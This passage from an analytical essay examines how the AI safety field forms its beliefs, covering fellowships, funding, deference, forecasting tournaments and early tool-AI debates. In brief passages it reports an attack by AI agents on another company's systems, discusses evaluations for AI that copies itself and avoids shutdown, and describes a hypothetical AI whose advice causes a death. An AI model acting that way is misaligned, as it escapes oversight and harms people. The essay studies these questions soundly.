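The study also came from a close community. Its editors told Hendrix that contributors to the special issue had reviewed one another's papers, and that earlier reviewers had often found such work too negative or too generalising about people. The editors thought those reviewers were protecting the community from criticism. In the same conversation, Ahmed warned policymakers against the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety. None of this refutes what she and her colleagues observed, but a reader who discounts the views of a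 close community has reason to discount this study somewhat too. Its account may also be out of date. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety has since widened to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems, in response to complaints that its ties to effective altruism had made it ideologically uniform.

### From first reading to first job

According to Transformer, the writings by Yudkowsky that drew many researchers into the field include a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Newcomers who want a career in the field often apply for a fellowship. The best known is MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows at a time with mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, so fellows learn the work from people at the organisations most likely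 to hire them. It reports that MATS has had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security.

MATS has become hard to enter. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that the programme made 126 offers from 2,203 applications for summer 2026, or 5.7%. MATS scored applicants for experimental research on research skills (50%), technical ability (35%) and soft skills (15%). They earned no marks for believing that AI is dangerous, but familiarity with the field did help, because MATS multiplied applicants' research scores by 0.6 if their experience was far from the mentors' subjects.

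Other parts of the process could favour people with particular views. A MATS (2026) review of five rounds of admissions found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type of reference. It also recommends keeping a "ToC alignment score" as a low-effort and effective screen. "ToC" usually stands for "theory of change", a person's account of how their work will reduce the risk. If it does here, an applicant whose account differs from the programme's is less likely to get in.

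Self-selection probably matters more than anything an admissions team does. It also affects research on the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about how researchers see the problem, warns that everyone interviewed was at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk. The disagreements it records are therefore among people who had already accepted the premise.

### Who pays for the work

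Most independent safety organisations depend on donors, and one donor is much larger than the rest. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists thirteen philanthropic funders.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
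| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others together | 32 | 138 |

Coefficient's share of these sums was about 72% in 2025 and should fall to about 54% in 2026. Both percentages are approximate because several entries are guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks of every kind. Even so, the growth is striking. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to all causes in 2025 at just over $1 billion.

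*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that counting funders is a poor test of concentration, and looks instead at how large the funders are and how much their grantees rely on them. A count also doesn't show when funders share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two people who supply most of Coefficient's money, provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder in the 2026 column, presents a different complication because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

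These figures show who can decide which projects go ahead. They don't show that anyone adopted a belief to please a donor, because a funder that looks for people who share its concerns will have grantees who agree with it even if it changes no one's mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people's views before and after a grant, or compare successful applicants with similar people who narrowly missed out. Ahmed's observations suggest that the money sometimes has little effect on belief. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to take a term off teaching and thought of the money as just another grant. The table also omits governments and AI companies' safety teams, so its percentages don't apply to the whole field.

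Researchers at the companies face a different pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that these reviews influenced which projects people were willing to start. Another said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If so, donors have an incentive to support alarming research, while companies have an incentive to hold it back. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, because they affect different people and different kinds of evidence.

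Personal ties connect these institutions. METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. He later led safety at a US government AI centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer, which reports these links and warns of groupthink, gets most of its funding from Coefficient. This is another sign of how few donors there are, but it also means that the largest donor funds criticism of the field.

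### Counting the same evidence twice

Close ties make it easy for researchers to defer, adopting a view because people they trust hold it, without assessing the reasons themselves. Some deference is unavoidable and often sensible, since nobody can check every argument. A handful of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* even thought that the field spends too much time on theories of how its work will help. Deference becomes a problem when people lose track of how much of the agreement around them comes from it.

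Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a training method produces models that scheme, which is odds of 1 to 9. An experiment then produces a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by three, which gives 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

Now suppose that she hasn't seen the experiment. Five colleagues tell her, separately, that they have learned of strong evidence for the claim, and all five mean the same result. If she takes their reports for five independent results, she will multiply by three five times:

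(1/9) × 3⁵ = 243/9 = 27, or odds of 27 to 1.

Her estimate would rise to about 96%, when the evidence supports only 25%. Mistaking even one repetition for new evidence would take her from 25% to 50%, and the next two would take her to 75% and 90%. If she then tells a sixth person that she is almost certain, she adds to the apparent evidence without having examined any of it.

She could avoid the mistake by asking each colleague what the evidence was. Some people in the field go further and ask one another for an "independent impression", which is what a person would think if they gave no weight to anyone else's opinion. The opposite mistake is just as large. If the five colleagues had each run a separate experiment, 96% would be the right estimate, and a critic who dismissed their agreement as groupthink would have an estimate of 25%, which is far too low.

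Deference does not always make people more worried. One participant in the 2020 survey hesitated to answer 65% because reputable colleagues would probably say 10%, so the pressure in that case was to give a lower number.

How often the field double-counts depends partly on how many of its results have independent support. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such support in ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. If that is typical, people who agree about a finding will usually be relying on one team's work. But Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers with such support runs from zero to 28%.

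### Why more communication can make a group less accurate

Double counting is an error in reasoning, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman has shown that a group can go wrong even if every member reasons correctly about all the evidence they receive. In simulations he published in 2007 and 2010, scientists choose between two methods. In a simple case, everyone knows how often the old method works, but nobody is sure about the new one, which is in fact slightly better. In each round, every scientist uses the method she currently thinks is better, reports the results to her contacts, and updates her beliefs on everything she has heard.

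Researchers don't use a method they think is worse, so once they all prefer an old method to a new one, they stop getting evidence about the new one. For example, ten researchers might test a new method that works 55% of the time, when the old one works 50% of the time. By bad luck, the first few trials fail. If all ten hear the results at once, they may all give up, and the group will never discover its mistake. If each of them talks to only two others, some will keep testing for several rounds before they hear of the failures, and their better results can persuade the others to return to the new method.

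Zollman found that groups in which everyone talked to everyone else agreed sooner, but groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better method. Stubborn individuals can help in a similar way, because they keep testing ideas that others have dropped. But if people are both stubborn and poorly connected, the group may take far too long to agree. His main historical example is the mistaken consensus on stomach ulcers.

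Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of the model in 2017 and found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options differ little, each trial provides little information, and few people are working on it. When evidence is plentiful, people in dense networks agree faster and are almost as accurate as those in sparse ones.

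Alignment research looks more like the hard case because the field is fairly small, its experiments are ambiguous, and researchers have to choose between methods. The surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability might be an example of premature agreement, since Dan Hendrycks, quoted by Transformer, attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The model is much less useful for explaining P(doom) because nobody can run repeated trials of an existential catastrophe.

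### Misjudging what colleagues think

People can only defer to the opinions they think their colleagues hold, and surveys have found that researchers sometimes misjudge these badly. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The NLP Community Metasurvey asked them whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the community they expected to agree. One statement was that enlarging existing methods with more data and computing power could solve practically any important problem in NLP. About 17% agreed, but respondents had on average predicted 47%. A likely cause is that the people who believed in scale were prominent and vocal.

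AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, put similar questions to more than a hundred alignment researchers in 2024. They too misjudged their colleagues, expecting more opposition than there was to alignment work that might also make AI systems more capable. Such a false impression can persist because people who expect disapproval keep quiet, and others take their silence for agreement. AE Studio promotes neglected approaches to alignment, so it had some interest in showing that the field was more open than it seemed. Both surveys are dated, since the first was finished before ChatGPT appeared and the second before most of today's safety researchers had applied to a fellowship or taken a job in the field.

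In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for the consensus among AI experts. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. But the lists are supposed to reflect influence, so they mislead only readers who treat them as a poll.

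### Established scientists who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to their present views differently. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for research on neural networks that led to modern AI. Their careers did not depend on AI safety, and believing that AI might be catastrophic cast doubt on their life's work.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He explained why to MIT Technology Review. He had long assumed that making AI systems more like brains would make them better, but he came to suspect that digital systems already had a better way of learning. Thousands of copies of a model can study different data and then pool what they learn by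 sharing their connection strengths, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly through language. Large models also seemed to store far more knowledge than a person does in far fewer connections. He had also been struck that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny.

Yoshua Bengio described how he changed his mind about AI risk in an August 2023 essay. He had known the main arguments for years from students and Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but hadn't taken them to heart. When ChatGPT came out, he first concentrated on its mistakes. Over the next few months he concluded that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or centuries away, would probably arrive within 5 to 20 years. He wrote that he had earlier avoided thinking about the risks because it is painful to believe that one's own work could do great harm, and that thinking about the future of his children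 and grandchild helped him face them.

By these accounts, the performance of language models persuaded both men that powerful AI was close. The argument that it would be dangerous had previously seemed to concern a distant future, and neither man was moved mainly by a new one. Their change of mind is some evidence that expert opinion responds to events, and it is hard to explain by recruitment or funding. Bengio's safety non-profit, LawZero, later took money from the field's usual donors, but he founded it two years after he changed his mind.

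Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are still not two independent pieces of evidence. The two have known each other for decades and were reacting to the same few language models, so their testimony overlaps, as the five colleagues' reports did. They are also famous partly because they changed their minds. LeCun had comparable expertise and saw the same systems, yet continued to reject the case for existential risk. A fair count would include the many senior researchers who looked at ChatGPT and kept their old opinions, whom newspapers had less reason to write about.

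### The case for close networks

Defenders of the field's close networks argue first that these networks spread results quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time at the pace of frontier AI. Researchers who know one another can share a result the same day. Trust also makes hiring easier. Alex Altair, who recently chose members for a small research team, said that he has to vet a stranger's application from the beginning, while he already knows what an acquaintance can do.

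Shared context has a similar benefit. People who have read the same background material can go straight to the weak step in an argument, without first explaining what scheming is or why anyone expects it. Their forums host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. But colleagues who share a background also share its blind spots. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, one typical answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

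The best argument for a close community is that it probably helped AI safety research survive its early years. For nearly a decade, a small group worked on the subject almost alone. Without one another's support, and without donors who shared their concern, many of them would probably have moved to a more respectable field. Zollman's model supports this argument. Dense ties within the group may have made its members too quick to agree with one another, but weak ties to the rest of computer science let them keep testing an idea that everyone else had dropped. The argument applies less well today. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and university departments now have plenty of students who want to work on safety, so the idea no longer needs a closed community to survive.

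## Do experts change their minds when they debate one another?

A close community can make up for its shared blind spots if its members argue with outsiders and change their minds when the outsiders are right. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice for AI risk, first in a tournament with 169 participants and then in an eight-week exchange between 22 people who disagreed strongly. Both times, the sceptics and the people worried about AI ended almost as far apart as they began. This may be because the sceptics still lacked information that the worried side had, or because the two sides differed over how far to trust a long argument about something that has never happened.

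### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives two reasons for holding it: to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accurate short-term forecasters hold distinctive views about long-term risks.

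Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read what another mixed team had written. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, so participants had little reason to withhold good ones.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

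Some readers thought the debate had been too shallow to count. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not encountered the arguments about extinction before, and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue with people who thought recent progress in AI was hype, because he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had mostly forgotten smart people held that view.

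### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its second study partly to answer these complaints. The study, which ran through April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to explain their disagreement. For the sceptical side, the organisers chose nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned side, they recruited 11 AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom they expected to put the chance above 10%.

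Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the study. Its staff also recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side, which may have made that side unrepresentative of worried researchers. But this can hardly explain why the sceptics kept their views. Open Philanthropy's staff helped choose the sceptics' background reading, and most of the sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The sceptics were taught more about the opposing case than the concerned participants were.

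The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Between calls, they argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
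|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more appeared to rise only because of a typing error in the initial forecast. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, which closed about a fifth of the gap between the two groups' medians. The arguments seem to have caused little of this change. Three of the six said governments and the public had responded to AI risk better than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and people outside the study were following the same news. Only one of the six cited something close to an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

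Another of the six moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which lowered the forecast because the study defined existential catastrophe narrowly. It meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control to AI didn't count, although most surveys of the field include it. But the narrow definition doesn't explain the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

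The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Its subtitle describes it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Adversarial collaboration has limits in other fields too. When researchers asked scholars about their own adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

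### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible causes of the disagreement: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, or they saw the world differently in ways that went beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents had written. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason to doubt extinction and the commercial pressure to be careless as a reason to fear it. Most participants were also satisfied with the other group, but three of the concerned participants were not, and a few people on both sides still felt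 misunderstood.

The sceptics' account of the case for worry didn't fully match the concerned group's own list. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the list began with a claim the sceptics left out, that survival requires many things to go right. This may have been an oversight, but the claim directly answers one of the sceptics' main arguments, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

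### What would change their minds

Next, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 whose outcome would change people's minds. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then estimated how likely the most promising events were, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if each one happened.

To compare the events, the researchers measured the "value of information", which is how much a person should expect to learn about the risk from finding out whether the event happened. Write p for the person's present estimate of the risk and q for the estimate after hearing the answer. The amount learned is

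D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the value of the question is the average of this over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

V = P(yes) × D(q if yes, p) + P(no) × D(q if no, p).

Measuring changes in logarithms rather than percentage points gives more weight to changes between small probabilities, such as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk.

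Take someone who puts the risk at 20%, and who sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 20%. With logarithms to base 10, she learns 0.0080 from a yes and 0.0027 from a no:

V = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045.

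The maximum possible value is 0.217, which she would get if an infallible oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen. Her question provides about 2% of that value, which is typical of the concerned group's leading cruxes. When the researchers took each person's single best question, the median was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

These low scores don't show that anyone was closed-minded. People's current estimates should already reflect any change they expect to make later. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of coming to believe that it exceeds 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

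The table gives median answers for four of the events. Each column's median is calculated separately, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
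| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

Each group's answers depended heavily on what people it respected would later think. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is mostly because trusted experts who changed their minds would probably have seen surprising new evidence, rather than because of conformity. Such deference is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a group relies on the others' reactions, the group may be slow to respond to evidence that any of them could have judged directly.

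Some much-discussed questions were not useful cruxes. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether AI had pushed American economic growth above 4% a year, or whether the government had required companies to test models before releasing them.

The researchers also measured how much the answer to each question would bring the two sides together. One of the best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theory but said that a real demonstration would move them, while the concerned group would take some comfort from several more years without one. Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on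 average. If the evaluators did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, compared with a median of 25% in the concerned group.

That question remains open until 2030. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is probably closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything they could have seen in 2023. But breaking into another company's systems does not establish that an AI system can also copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down. The criteria were also disputed from the start. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion was much harder than the rest for models that need specialised hardware, since people would need a team of engineers to do the same. The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published end in May 2023, so only new forecasts from the same 22 people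 could show whether the sceptics have become more worried, as they predicted, or have found reasons to discount what happened.

### Disagreement about when, and about where to start

The groups were closer on some long-term questions than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

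The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years. So the people the study labelled sceptics mostly doubted that a catastrophe would come soon, and many thought their own estimates worryingly high. One called a 1% risk "a high risk". I would not rely on the agreement about the next millennium, though, because most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

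The remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both starting points rest on real history, and more facts about AI would not settle which one applies.

### Who was right about the near future?

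By 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Four of these were about AI benchmarks. Three were about the best scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

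| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on these benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was between two and four times as high as the superforecasters'. All four results reflect the same surge in the ability of language models, so the odds in favour of the experts as forecasters of AI are probably much nearer to those from a single question than to the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios, which counts the same evidence more than once.

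The experts may also have been right about AI because they tended to expect fast technological progress in general. That tendency made their forecasts about climate technology worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Across all the questions the institute could check, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

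The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy with how worried they were about long-term risks, and found no meaningful correlation for any of the risks. An outsider therefore can't use accuracy up to 2025 to decide whose estimates for 2100 to believe.

The results still weaken one argument that some sceptics made in the later study, that AI dangerous enough to cause extinction would not arrive before 2100, because progress has been faster than almost anyone expected. But a person surprised by an Olympiad medal can still hold the sceptics' other views, that killing everyone is very hard or that people will learn to control AI in time, because those claims are not about test scores. The next set of forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

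### Do sceptics lack information?

Field argues that they do. The answers to his survey fell into two patterns. People who thought of future AI as a tool with no goals of its own also tended to think that we can always switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to want researchers to worry. Field found these patterns by looking for correlations between statements, some as weak as 0.25, so they show which beliefs tended to go together and don't divide the respondents into two camps.

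Those who knew the field's ideas were less likely to see AI as a mere tool. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had no clear connection with whether people thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

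Since correlation does not establish causation, Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. The readings were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a vivid account of near-term AGI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinion shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

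This is weak evidence that arguments don't work. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, and nobody was likely to revise their view of humanity's future in under five minutes. Some of the written comments are more revealing than the averages, because they came from people who had understood the argument and objected to the kind of reasoning it used. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another saw no evidence in it, only the usual drama.

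An hour of argument had more effect on an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 people chose a range for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment both before and after the event. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only about six points and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

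Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The study has weaknesses. One of its two authors was the speaker, there was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People also had to answer on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The experts were self-described, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Two experts changing their answers could easily be due to chance.

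Even so, one result counts against the idea that the two sides disagree because one is better informed. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave no higher estimates than people who knew little about it. If knowing the arguments generally made people worried, the well-informed should have started out more worried. Lack of information seems to explain why a good speaker can move a newcomer, but it explains much less about why a superforecaster who has spent 80 hours on the subject still gives an estimate of 0.12%.

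### How far to trust a long argument

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

The sceptics' distrust has a mathematical basis. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But the concerned group can set up the same calculation the other way round. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% risk. None of these made-up inputs looks extreme, yet the second risk is about 170 times the first. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. An AI system far more capable than its overseers could make every safeguard fail at once, and one early warning could prompt people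 to strengthen them all.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the contrast means. One suggested that it comes from what each side has to argue, not from temperament. Sceptics can point out that AI has never destroyed a civilisation, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain in several steps why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the worried side's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for making them. He said that an argument is probably not strong enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. He added that safety researchers have more at stake, since their work is some of the most important in history if they are right.

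His point about motives is fair, but he puts too much weight on the superforecasters. Their track records come mainly from short-term questions, and they gave the actual results on the four AI benchmarks an average probability of less than 10%. Their refusal to change their minds is some evidence against the argument for catastrophe, but it isn't conclusive.

If worried people do rely on longer arguments, this should show in how they speak. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, since revised), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in episodes from 2018 to March 2026. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference of 0.38 premises is small but too consistent to be chance.

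The researchers then compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk in over 9,000 pairs of arguments to find the premises on which they disagreed. On average, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems defending people against bad ones. Yampolskiy replies that although defences have caught up with past technologies, this is no comfort because there is no second chance after an extinction.

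Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but this check did not cover the later step of deciding which disagreements were basic. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample, and what they say in public may differ from what convinced them. Despite these limits, Koçak and colleagues give some reason to think that the two sides disagree more about particular steps, such as whether failures would be recoverable, than about using steps at all.

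Participants in the collaboration knew each other's arguments and still kept their views, which fits a difference in trust in long arguments better than a lack of information. But the collaboration could not show whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only this one. If it trusts only this one, that trust restates the group's position on AI rather than explaining it. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether the same contrast appears in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse. Researchers could test this by giving both groups long arguments about unrelated events that will soon be settled and scoring their predictions.

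## What happened to the main objections to the argument for catastrophic risk?

Critics have weakened several of the arguments that first led people to fear advanced AI, yet most AI safety researchers still fear it. Some critics conclude that the field would hold this view whatever happened to the arguments for it. Defenders reply that researchers have found better arguments. Four long disputes help decide between these explanations: whether advanced AI could be a mere tool, whether it would improve itself suddenly, whether a rational machine must maximise something, and whether training tends to produce AIs that scheme.

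### Could advanced AI be a tool?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities, and donors kept asking him about the Institute. The Institute expected an AGI to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. It wanted to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" function, which would give the highest scores to outcomes people would want.

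He thought the plan was reckless. He believed complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, so he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that a machine was Friendly. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter, for example because less general AI might change the world beyond recognition before an AGI arrived.

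Karnofsky's best-known objection was that an AGI need not act. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user and explains the calculation. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Such a machine would have no reason to deceive anyone, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent later.

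Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft and said he generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. He put tool AI in the second group. Yudkowsky then replied that showing a plan to a person is itself an action with effects. To explain a plan well, the machine has to model the user and choose its words by their effect on the user's beliefs. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also argued that people could not check many answers, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cure for cancer.

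Yudkowsky also denied that software usually waits for permission. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy shares in fractions of a second, because asking a person would take too long. This was a good reply to Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software can run as a tool. Yudkowsky's list of famous computer scientists who had not proposed tool AI was weaker. It helped excuse the Institute for not discussing the idea but did not show that the idea was wrong.

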